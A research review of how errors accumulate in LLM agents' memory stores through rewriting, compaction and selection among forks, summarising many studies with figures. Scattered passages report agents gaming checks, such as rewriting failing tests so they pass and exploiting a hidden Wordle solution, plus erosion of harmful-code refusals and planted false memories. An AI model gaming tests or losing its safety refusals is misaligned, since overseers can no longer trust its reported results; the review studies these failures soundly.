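In the paper's best-known result, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 53% on 19 puzzles it had already solved, even though it was given correct solutions at every update. The abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but the body gives it as about 46%. The body is right, because the figure shows GPT-5.4 still solving 10 of the 19.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 puzzles with notes that it had written in one pass over all the solutions. Streaming therefore seemed to reduce the score by eight puzzles, or 42 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the comparison ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with batched notes and 55.8% with streamed ones. This reduced the gap to 14 points, but batched notes now seemed harmful too.

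They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without memory:

| | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one pass through the stream | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

After one pass, the average success rate had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The notes apparently made the model more reliable on some puzzles but misled it on others.

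In another example, the store contained a single note after ten passes through a set of 19 puzzles. The note was an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It followed the note and got none of the ten test grids right, but got all ten right without the note.

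Some of this harm is avoidable if the model relies less on its notes. When the model used streamed notes, an automatic prompt optimiser raised its accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The optimised prompt instructed the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

### Three causes

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways generalising goes wrong. One is misgrouping, when the model draws a single lesson from tasks that work differently. GPT-5.4 wrote one note about frames with instructions to find an object outside the frame with the same shape as one inside, and to mark the inner object's centre with the outer one's colour. The shape comparison belongs to another kind of puzzle and the coloured mark to a third, and no puzzle in the set combined them. When the model could wait, it did learn to keep examples of all six kinds, but only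 after seeing 568 puzzles, and forced updates made it generalise long before that.

A second cause is that lessons lose the conditions under which they apply. A ScienceWorld note advised that a lighter, fire or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance, which is true of melting but not of freezing. As GPT-5.4-mini worked through 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a store built from all the tasks so far gathered overgeneralised notes about five times as fast as one built only from the current task, according to labels assigned by another language model. In the ALFWorld store, after 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 notes opened with advice to always light objects with the desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved the lamp.

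The third cause, overfitting, occurs when the agent sees too narrow a range of tasks. After repeated updates on one kind of puzzle, the notes still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because the model had described its examples instead of the rule behind them.

Failed attempts can add errors too. When the researchers included them among the raw records, GPT-5.4 wrote a rule about letter-like shapes whose strokes shift sideways, although no puzzle worked that way. The researchers traced the rule to a line of code that recurred in the failed solutions. Two of the five notes left at the end of the run were versions of the rule.

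### The data or the rewriting

The main evidence against blaming the data comes from comparing notes written in one pass with notes written in a stream. The same model wrote both from the same correct solutions, using the same prompts. If the solutions had been misleading or incomplete, the one-pass notes should have suffered equally. On ALFWorld, however, streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap either, since padding the puzzle prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points.

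Repeated updating can still do damage in more than one way. To separate them, the researchers had GPT-5.4 update its store after every puzzle and restricted what it could see or change. These are its scores after 400 steps:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |

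Without any memory, the agent scored 38.6%. A version that could delete notes but not edit them scored 64.0%, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues call rewriting notes in place the most damaging part of the update. In their table, however, banning edits added about 7 points, roughly the standard deviation between runs, while hiding the earlier notes added another 20. Much of the harm may therefore come from basing new notes on flawed old ones, even when the old notes are left unchanged.

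That benefit vanished when the model read eight puzzles per update. The researchers think this is because earlier notes also help the model place new material, and because fewer updates mean fewer chances to pass an error on.

Raw solutions kept in full scored 76.6%, higher than even the best streamed notes. This suggests that the model loses some information when it first turns a record into a note, before any rewriting.

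### How much each rewrite loses

An agent's error rate need not be constant, unlike U in Haigh's model. In the puzzle experiment with one puzzle per update, accuracy fell from 51.8% at step 100 to 41.0% at step 200, then rose slightly to 43.2% at step 400. With 32 puzzles per update, there was no lasting decline, and accuracy was 56.2% at step 100 and 59.0% at step 400.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked which instructions survive repeated compaction, in which a coding agent's summary replaces its earlier context. The agents had to recreate an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no derivative work. The rules appeared only in the opening message, so each summary had to restate them. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the summary after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth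 and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

The first compaction removed 31% of the rules, and each of the next nine removed about 7% of those left. The later figures may overstate the trend, because they are probably weighted towards the GPT models, which compacted often and lost more rules.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found a smaller initial loss. They placed 20 project constraints in a long simulated conversation and compacted it three times. 91% of the constraints remained after the first round, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. Each round also compressed the text further relative to the original, so the three losses are not strictly comparable.

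The most detailed measurements are of errors in documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to make a change to a document and then undo it, ten times, so a model that made no errors would end with the original text. Each edit took place in a new session, so the document passed between sessions much as a memory store passes down a serial lineage.

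| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, had the first loss rate continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |

The percentages measure similarity to the original. All three models lost less per edit in later rounds. One possible reason is that the most fragile content is lost first. Most documents also had fewer than ten kinds of edit, so later rounds repeated earlier ones and would have affected the same vulnerable content. The ratchet slowed similarly in Schoenmeyr and Wilke's simulated genomes.

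GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but after 20 edits their scores had fallen to 48.3% and 64.1%. A short test of a memory system could be similarly misleading about how it performs over longer use.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) points out that almost nobody measures repeated compaction. In the paper's small test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly summarised its memory while reading a long document containing twelve facts. At the end it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it summarised most often. Because the model was so small, the result is weak evidence about current agents.

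### How these errors differ from mutations

Unlike the mutations in Haigh's model, updates to a memory store often help, especially early on, because they add lessons along with errors. An agent can therefore improve while errors accumulate, and its score may not fall until long after the first bad note.

Some losses do no harm. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that, across 126 software tasks with constraints on how to do the work, one method of shortening the context retained only 0.8% of the constraints. The agents still complied with 80.2% of them, against an upper bound of 97.6%. In many cases the agents may have done what the lost constraint required by default, though their earlier work may also have preserved traces of it. Since U counts only harmful errors, it should be lower than the rate at which details disappear.

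A language model's errors also tend towards its defaults, whereas mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs. Zahn and Chana chose constraints that went against common practice, such as allowing seven retries instead of the usual three. Once the summary had lost such a constraint, the model went back to the default and continued with full confidence.

A similar bias appears in real use. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user constraints from 44 coding sessions and checked which ones survived the next compaction. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary keeps the information required to continue, which doesn't include prohibitions. In the experiment with the three rules, the prompt included an explicit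 instruction to keep constraints.

If errors are biased, separate lineages may make the same ones. Zhang and colleagues' ten repeats offer some indirect evidence, assuming that each run built its own store. After one pass, GPT-5.4 solved the 33 puzzles about 55% of the time. If its failures had been spread randomly across the puzzles, each puzzle would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of going unsolved in all ten runs. Eleven of the 33 went unsolved every time. The runs may have shared a puzzle order, which could account for some of the overlap.

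Shared errors would weaken Muller's remedy, since forks that have all lost the same rule cannot restore it to one another. Using different models might help, because some lose more rules than others. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Predictable errors are easier to prepare for. An operator who knows that prohibitions and unusual settings are most at risk can check those notes first, or state them more than once. According to *Lost in Context Compaction*, repeating a constraint improves its chance of surviving, but most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions.

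## Whether stored errors persist, spread or fade

Agents can correct or delete a bad note, but how often they do so and whether this restores information the lineage has lost depend on the kind of error.

### False notes and lost details

Evidence against a false note usually lies outside the store. If a note gives the wrong build command, the command fails, and the agent can look up the right one. A lost detail gives no such signal. If a summary drops a user's instruction to leave the billing code alone, editing that code produces no error message, and nothing in the code shows that the instruction existed. The agent can recover it only from a surviving copy, such as the raw record or an older version of the store, or by asking the user.

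Deleting a false note can stop it from misleading an agent, but the agent may still lack the information it needs. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents that had a correct record, a corrupted version of it or no record, with the rest of their memory unchanged. Over 150 cases, agents scored 80.7% on outcomes with the correct record and 45.3% with no record, which was modestly better than with the corrupted version.

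Deleting a stored error is sometimes enough to correct an agent's behavior. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that was among the weakest tower builders in its group. Its memory file contained the false belief that placing blocks does not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. It needed no replacement note, presumably because it could find out what placing does by trying it.

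Privacy research has found that copies of deleted text often survive. In a test run for *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting a message leaves the memories derived from it in place. Version 2.2.1 of the memory system mem0 also writes the old text of a deleted memory to a history table. *MemCut* (2026) found that much of the information a user had asked to delete could still be recovered from other memories after a clean-up. These copies may preserve a lost detail, but they can also keep a false claim in use after someone has deleted the original note.

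A surviving copy also helps little unless something prompts the agent to look for it. Summaries tend to drop prohibitions and unusual settings, and the project itself often contains no sign of them, so some of the most likely losses are also among the hardest to reverse.

### False notes that survive contrary evidence

An agent may keep a note even after an observation shows that it is wrong. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose memory is a short summary that a model rewrites after every action. In one episode, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The new summary corrected the agent's location but still described the pot as containing the substance.

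The false claim about the pot persisted through several more observations of an empty pot. It then became vague and disappeared, without the model ever stating that the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but later got it wrong again. Choi and colleagues use the term "self-consistency bias" for the persistence of claims that were already false in the previous summary. They chose this one episode after the fact, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

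An agent may also never collect evidence that a note is wrong. The tower builder had little reason to try placing blocks while its memory contained a note against it. Acting on a false conclusion can even produce observations that seem to support it, which *Belief Memory* (2026) calls self-reinforcing error. The note about fixing the test rather than the code could have this effect, because a rewritten test passes and the task looks like a success. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several competing conclusions with probabilities, so that the less likely ones remain available if the evidence changes.

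### Copying earlier mistakes

Errors can spread through raw records even when nobody summarises them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store each completed task with its solution and retrieve similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's solution resembled the stored solution, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. This helps when the stored solution is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and its new solution becomes another bad example.

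They tested three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. All began with a small set of examples and differed in what they added:

| Solutions added to the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
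| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything left two of the agents worse off than storing nothing new and made almost no difference to the third. Storing only what a language model approved helped greatly with health records, but on the driving task it was still worse than storing nothing new. The strictest check worked best for all three agents, but it requires knowing the right answer, which a working agent rarely does.

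To measure the harm from errors alone, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored solution with the correct path. When the agent stored everything, or stored only what a language model approved, it fell further and further behind this error-free version. With the strict check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent was slightly ahead. The agents never deleted anything, so the strict check worked by keeping errors out, and the comparison does not show that an agent can recover from errors already in its store.

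### How a deleted error can return

It is harder to stop the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe, in which a deleted rule comes back from the logs of work the agent did while following it. In the testing example, an operator might delete the bad note but keep a log in which the agent rewrote a test and everything then passed. At the next consolidation, the model could derive from this log the rule that failing tests should be fixed by rewriting them.

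Their analysis multiplies three probabilities to get the chance that one attempt at writing a note adds a faulty note with a faulty ancestor. Exposure, q, is the chance that the logs used to write the new note include work done with a faulty note in view. α is the chance that the new note is faulty too, given exposure. η is the chance that the system admits the new note to its permanent store, given exposure and a faulty new note. If q were 0.5, α 0.4 and η 0.5, the overall chance would be 10%.

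The split shows where someone could intervene. Excluding logs made under a faulty note brings q to zero, and rejecting every faulty candidate brings η to zero. Deleting only the original rule does neither, and it leaves any notes that a model has already derived from the logs. But someone can delete those notes too, and Wang and colleagues say the remaining influence "need not be irreversible".

The evidence for error reproduction is indirect. The researchers did not know which notes were false, so they flagged a note if agents had retrieved it in at least three test episodes and succeeded at least five percentage points less often in those episodes than in the others. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, notes with at least one flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than notes with none. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on the household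 tasks of ALFWorld.

Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Agents often fail at hard tasks, so even sound notes retrieved for those tasks may be flagged. Notes written from the logs of those tasks will tend to be retrieved for hard tasks again and flagged too. The paper also gives no group sizes, so the 55-point gap could rest on very few notes. It presents the result as a descriptive association and states that its analysis does not establish inevitable long-run decline.

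A separate experiment tested only whether a faulty rule changes performance. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills, one with a correct procedure and one with an incorrect one, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks. It completed 40% with the correct skills, 23% with no skills and 20% with the incorrect skills. The gap between 23% and 20% is one task, so the incorrect skills did little harm compared with having none. The experiment ended before the model wrote any new notes. A direct test of whether errors reproduce would be to plant a false rule, let the agent work, delete the rule and check whether it reappears more often than it arises in an agent that never had it.

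### Following a planted error

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted errors in conversations and followed them without deleting the source. They distinguished two routes by which an assistant's wrong answer can affect later answers. It can enter the assistant's memory, or it can lead the user to base the next question on a false premise. To separate these routes, the researchers continued each dialogue in four versions, with no error, with the error only in memory, with it only in the answer to which a simulated user replied, and with it in both places.

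The study used 144 dialogues of 15 turns each, with the error at turn 3. The two models tested, Qwen2.5 and OLMo3, have about 7 billion parameters each, far fewer than the models behind current agents. The researchers kept only the dialogues in which the error entered the memory, 125 for Qwen2.5 and 120 for OLMo3, so the results concern how long errors last, not how often they get in.

The error's effect on ordinary answers faded quickly. One turn after the error, it raised the share of answers containing the false claim by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 64 for OLMo3. By the twelfth turn, the increases had fallen to 4 and 7 points. But an error can be absent from ordinary answers just because the conversation has moved on. When the researchers asked about the affected fact directly, the effect was 94 and 77 points after one turn, and it lasted longer. Errors that entered through memory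 had longer-lasting effects than errors that entered through the user's questions.

Whether the error persisted also depended on how the memory worked. In the main experiment, the model rewrote its memory after every turn, and the error gradually disappeared. When the system instead stored each turn as a separate entry, the error remained. The disappearance does not show that rewriting corrects errors, because repeated rewriting also loses true details, and the study tracked only the planted error. Choi and colleagues likewise note that updates that discard history can remove useful facts along with errors.

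The researchers also tried repairing the dialogue just before the third turn after the error. They measured how much more often Qwen2.5 repeated the false claim, when asked directly, than it did in the error-free dialogue:

| What the researchers restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | |
| The dialogue, including the user's questions | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
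| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The near-complete recovery in the last row is unsurprising, because restoring both components removes almost every place where the error could remain. The researchers also knew exactly what was wrong and when it happened. An operator with an old checkpoint could make a similar repair, but would first have to notice the error.

The second row roughly indicates what forking alone might achieve. A fork that inherits its parent's notes but starts a new conversation has a clean dialogue but a contaminated memory. If the comparison holds, a fresh conversation would remove only about a quarter of the error's effect.

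### A simple model of the load

Whether errors accumulate depends on how these processes balance. A simple formula illustrates this:

next load = load × (1 − r + b) + U

The load is the average number of errors in the store. In each generation, r is the share of existing errors that someone corrects or removes, b is the number of new errors that each existing one causes, and U is the number that arise independently. The values below are only illustrative because none of the studies above measured r or b.

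If errors are corrected faster than they reproduce (r > b), the load settles at U / (r − b). With r = 0.1 and U = 0.2, or one new error every five generations, the load settles at 2 when errors do not reproduce and at 4 when b = 0.05. Reproduction at half the rate of correction therefore doubles the load. If b exceeds r, the load grows without limit. In a strict ratchet, r = 0 and no error ever goes away.

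These are the loads for a lineage that starts with a clean store and has U = 0.2:

| r | b | After 8 generations | After 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 4 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 20 | Rises steadily |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 522 | Rises ever faster |
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 20 | Rises steadily |

The third and fifth rows are identical, even though the lineage in the third row corrects a tenth of its errors in every generation, so counting errors alone would not distinguish that lineage from a strict ratchet. The table also shows why short experiments reveal so little. Liu's chain had eight agents, and after eight generations the fastest-growing load is less than one error above the slowest-growing.

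Wang and colleagues' α is the share of new notes that turn out faulty after exposure, including those that would have been faulty anyway. They warn that it is "not an offspring count, a causal effect, or a growth factor", so it does not measure b. To find b, one would need to know how many extra faulty notes each existing one causes per generation.

A single value of r also doesn't distinguish false notes from lost details. Suppose that U consists of 0.1 false notes and 0.1 lost details per generation, and that errors don't produce further errors. If agents correct a tenth of the false notes each generation, the number of false notes settles at 1. If no copies of the lost details survive, the store has lost 10 details after 100 generations, and the number is still rising. Someone who checked the notes only for false statements would miss these losses. A genome with a fixed number of genes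 eventually runs out of genes to break, but a working agent keeps adding details, so its losses can keep growing.

In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a memory with a fixed number of slots whose contents the system can replace. They count a slot as bad if the system credits it with successes to which it did not contribute, which is not quite the same as holding a false note. If a good slot turns bad with a probability of at most γ per step, and a bad one recovers with a probability of at least λ, the long-run share of bad slots is at most γ / (γ + λ). With γ = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the bound is one slot in six. It requires λ to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to errors that nobody can correct.

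### When errors reinforce one another

Both formulas assume that the rates stay constant however many errors the store contains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, which tested a store that agents could add to but never edit. The store began with ten records of one invented fact, such as a financial figure for a fictional company, and in the main test nine of them had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight records drawn at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store.

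The runs tended to end at an extreme. In eight of the first 15, false records made up less than a third of the store at the end. In the other seven they made up more than half, and in six of those more than 93%. In a larger set of 220 runs, the false figure took over in 173, and false records mostly disappeared in 39. The models were more likely to repeat the false figure when more of the records they were shown contained it, so an early majority tended to grow. Larger models did no better, and the false figure took over in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

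The one true record stayed in the store throughout these runs, so no information was lost. By the end, though, it could be one of 160 records, and a random draw of eight would then include it only 5% of the time, alongside seven false ones. An error can therefore be reversible in principle even when the agent has almost no chance of reversing it unaided.

Some obvious safeguards made little difference or did harm. When the system accepted only answers that agreed with the majority of existing records, the store became about 99% false with every model. A fixed number of verified answers helped most when supplied early. The false figure took over in 47% of runs without them, 20% when they came at the start and 40% when they came at the end.

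The experiment is harsher than ordinary use in some respects. Its fact was invented, so the models had no knowledge to check the records against. In tests with real facts, models that saw only false records repeated them 71% of the time when they knew little about the subject and 41% when they knew more. An agent's notes about a private project are closer to the case where the model knows little. The experiment also retrieved records at random, which is unusual. Choosing them by similarity to the question changed the takeover rate by 50 percentage points in one condition.

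Chance also affected the outcome. Every store began with the same proportion of false records, but with three of the five models in the first 15 runs, the false figure took over in some runs and not in others. Forks of one contaminated store could diverge in the same way, with one recovering while another becomes almost entirely wrong.

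## Selection among forks and why it can miss errors

Forks of the same contaminated store can end up very different, so it matters which one becomes the next parent. Suppose an operator starts ten forks from one memory store, gives them a week's work, keeps one and retires the other nine, then starts ten more from the store of the fork it kept. Choosing which fork to keep is selection, and a serial lineage involves no such choice. Selection need not be deliberate, since a script may keep the fork with the highest test score, or a company may keep the version that customers rate best.

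Selection acts on an error only if the error affects which fork becomes a parent. In Haigh's model, s measures this effect. For agents, s can differ greatly from the harm a note does. A false note that makes an agent delete a customer's archive once a year is very harmful, but its s is zero if no test involves archives.

### Haigh's formula with ten forks or a thousand

Nobody has measured U or s for memory stores, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each fork gains a false note once every five generations on average (U = 0.2), and each false note makes a fork 5% less likely to become a parent (s = 0.05). Haigh's formula for the least-loaded class, N × e^(−U/s), then gives the expected number of forks without errors:

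| Number of forks | U = 0.2 | U = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 135 |

With ten forks and U = 0.2, there will usually be no error-free fork. If all ten start from a clean store, the expected number of error-free forks falls below one after about 17 generations. Halving the error rate increases that number more than sevenfold in the long run, which would otherwise take more than seven times as many forks. By Etheridge and colleagues' rule of thumb, the ratchet would click at a moderate rate in a population of 1,000 with U = 0.2 (γ = 0.75) and only rarely with U = 0.1 (γ = 0.43).

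A serial lineage with U = 0.2 carries 10 errors on average after 50 generations, whatever the value of s. Ten forks do only somewhat better when each error reduces fitness by just 5%, because with so few forks, chance usually determines which survive. A standard approximation from population genetics gives about 0.12 lasting errors per generation, or roughly 6 in 50 generations. A very large population that started without errors would carry about 3.7 by then.

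In Haigh's model, parents with fewer mutations are slightly more likely to leave offspring. An operator who always keeps the best fork selects much more strongly. If that operator could see every error and kept the fork with the fewest out of ten, the lineage would gain an error only when all ten forks gained one in the same generation, a chance of about 1 in 26 million. Keeping the cleaner of just two forks would cut the total after 50 generations from 10 errors to fewer than 2. A handful of forks is therefore enough if the operator can tell which has the fewest errors, but that is hard to do.

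### Assumptions that do not carry over

In Haigh's model, every error is equally harmful. Real errors vary in severity, and mild ones may be the most common. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* estimates that only 7.5% of mutations in yeast slow growth by more than 1%, while another 88% do less harm than that. Most growth tests can't detect these milder mutations individually, though together they lower fitness significantly. Nobody knows whether memory errors follow the same pattern.

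The harm an error does also depends on the other notes in the store. A wrong build command does little harm if another note gives the right one. But if one note lists the test server as safe to wipe, and another gives the live server's address as the test server's, the notes may cause no trouble until an agent reads both. False notes can also reinforce one another, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

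Finally, Haigh's mutations arise independently in each offspring, whereas forks run the same model and often meet similar tasks. If a misleading error message leads all ten forks to write the same false note, the operator can't avoid that note by choosing a different fork.

### Errors too small or too rare to affect the score

Test scores vary even when nothing about an agent changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 2 points. Two forks with identical stores would therefore often get different scores.

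With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these are the chances that the cleaner of two forks scores higher:

| Cost of the error | One run each | Average of nine runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 52% | 56% |
| 0.5 points | 59% | 76% |
| 2 points | 83% | over 99% |

By a standard calculation, detecting a 2-point difference four times out of five also takes about nine runs per fork, which on this test is 4,500 attempted tasks per fork. Detecting a half-point difference equally well would take about 140 runs per fork.

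A false note that ruins one task in 200 lowers the score on a representative test by half a point. If the test includes no such task, the note doesn't affect the score, and extra runs won't reveal it. Errors that the test misses build up as fast among 1,000 forks as in a serial lineage. If the test misses a quarter of new false notes, or 0.05 per generation, the average fork will carry 2.5 of them after 50 generations, regardless of the number of forks.

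Selection among forks probably misses lost prohibitions. For example, if a fork's memory no longer includes an instruction not to edit the billing code, a test of whether a new feature works won't reveal that the agent also edited that code.

### False notes that spread with useful ones

Forking copies the whole store, so an operator who chooses among forks cannot keep one note and reject another. Suppose one fork has learned a skill that raises its score by five points and has also written a false note that lowers it by one. It beats a sibling with neither by four points, so the operator selects it, and every later fork inherits both the skill and the false note. The operator also loses any true notes that only the retired siblings had written.

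Biologists call this hitchhiking, and the evidence on how much harm it does is mixed even in yeast. The yeast paper describes one comparison in which asexual lines were less fit than sexual ones, which the researchers who made the comparison attributed to harmful hitchhikers. In another study, only about 3% of hitchhiking mutations were significantly harmful, and one of the 116 tested lowered fitness by more than 1%. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* suggests that both results could be right, because many apparently neutral mutations may be slightly harmful.

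Private information can also hitchhike. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that descendants that inherit a whole memory snapshot may carry details about an earlier agent's users into work for other people. After ten generations, a memory store could contain information about ten groups of users.

The descendants of one successful agent can quickly take over a population. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent reads before a task. The agents answered arithmetic questions for money over 25 rounds. When one went bankrupt, a language model wrote its replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

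In one market, agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. In eight of its ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in a control that removed agents and chose parents at random. The prompts were short, and each rewrite could drop any line, so a hitchhiking error was less likely to persist than in an exact copy of a memory store.

### When the score favours the error

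Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment also produced behaviour that nobody had asked for. In the market that charged for tokens but did not fine wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as prompts that discouraged reasoning spread. One evolved prompt contained the instruction "Do not write a single word". A second market fined agents for wrong answers instead of charging for tokens, and accuracy there rose to 94%. No agent knew the rules or received feedback, so the difference came from selection among prompts.

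Rewriting text does not always make it worse. In the control without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the rewriting model tended to make prompts more elaborate, which would have helped with arithmetic.

Customer ratings can also favour bad lessons. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with memory. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The study followed only one agent, but an operator who chose among forks by rating would probably prefer this agent to a fork that had refused the refund.

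In another test, models received invented histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never took it without those histories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a similar drift towards unsafe behaviour when a simulated user gives biased feedback over three rounds.

Selection for one ability can also erode another that nobody tests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of software tasks. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. An operator who compared forks only on software tasks would have missed the change.

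Memory can help a shortcut persist once an agent finds it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten-game series of the word puzzle Wordle, with memory carried from game to game and a hidden way to get the solution. The models often needed several games to find it, but after cheating once they almost always cheated again. If forks were ranked by score, those that cheated would tend to be selected.

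An operator could ask a language model to judge the work, but the judge may miss the same errors as the agent. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store past answers with a grade from the agent itself or a related model. Wrong answers received inflated grades, and the agents relied most on the most overrated answers. Stronger judges graded more accurately, but their mistakes still correlated with those of the original graders.

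In one version of the model, the chance of retrieving a note with grade Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), so a smaller T means a stronger preference for high grades. For example, a store might hold 90 correct notes graded 1 and 10 wrong notes that deserve 0. If T is 0.5 and the grades are accurate, the wrong notes make up 1.5% of retrievals. If the agent instead grades the wrong notes 0.8, their share rises to 6.9%.

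On a test of writing database queries, an agent with self-graded memory still did slightly better than one without memory, scoring 54.0% compared with 52.4%. A version that used independent signals to lower inflated grades scored 56.9%. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a check is useful only if its mistakes differ from the agent's, which may be true of running the code or looking up a fact.

### What evolved in tiny self-replicating models

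Experiments on much simpler systems show what selection keeps and loses over many generations. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze evolved models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the models behind current agents. The evolved models had genomes, not memory stores, and wrote no notes about their work, so the results apply to memory only by analogy.

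In most of these experiments, the genome was a text containing the program that trained the next model. One population began with a model that passed this text on without errors to only 5.5% of its offspring. The population held 100 models, and those that copied themselves accurately and with few resources left more descendants. After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies had risen to 92%, and all 88 models that could still reproduce carried the same two mutations.

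An earlier population died out in generation 18 because Hintze had selected only for speed of replication. Mutation had destroyed the genes that controlled training in one individual, so it barely trained and replicated very quickly. It took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17, and its offspring could not reproduce.

Hintze followed three single lineages with extra material in their genomes to see what happens to text that selection doesn't act on. At each step, the offspring competed and one of the best replaced the parent, even if it was worse.

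| Extra material | What selection rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short story of 2,141 bytes | Accurate, cheap copying | Copying became over 20,000 times cheaper, while the story lost its title and shrank to 1,282 bytes |
| 100 facts | Accurate, cheap copying | No improvement in copying; after 300 steps, 26 facts had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly |
| 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game | Game score | The score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 in 107 steps |

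Selection may have favoured losing the story, since a shorter genome takes fewer resources to copy. Memory stores could lose true notes in the same way if an operator preferred forks that used fewer tokens.

In the game lineage, even the copying program deteriorated. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources each copy used, but selection depended only on the game score. At step 97, the part of the program that varied the 64 letters could no longer write three of the twelve possible letters. An agent's instructions for maintaining its memory could deteriorate similarly if they were part of the inherited store and no test covered them.

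In another experiment, the genome was the model's weights, which produced a program that both copied them with random changes and controlled the player in the same game. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At every rate, average accuracy rose from 50% to only 57–60% and then stalled, because most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying program.

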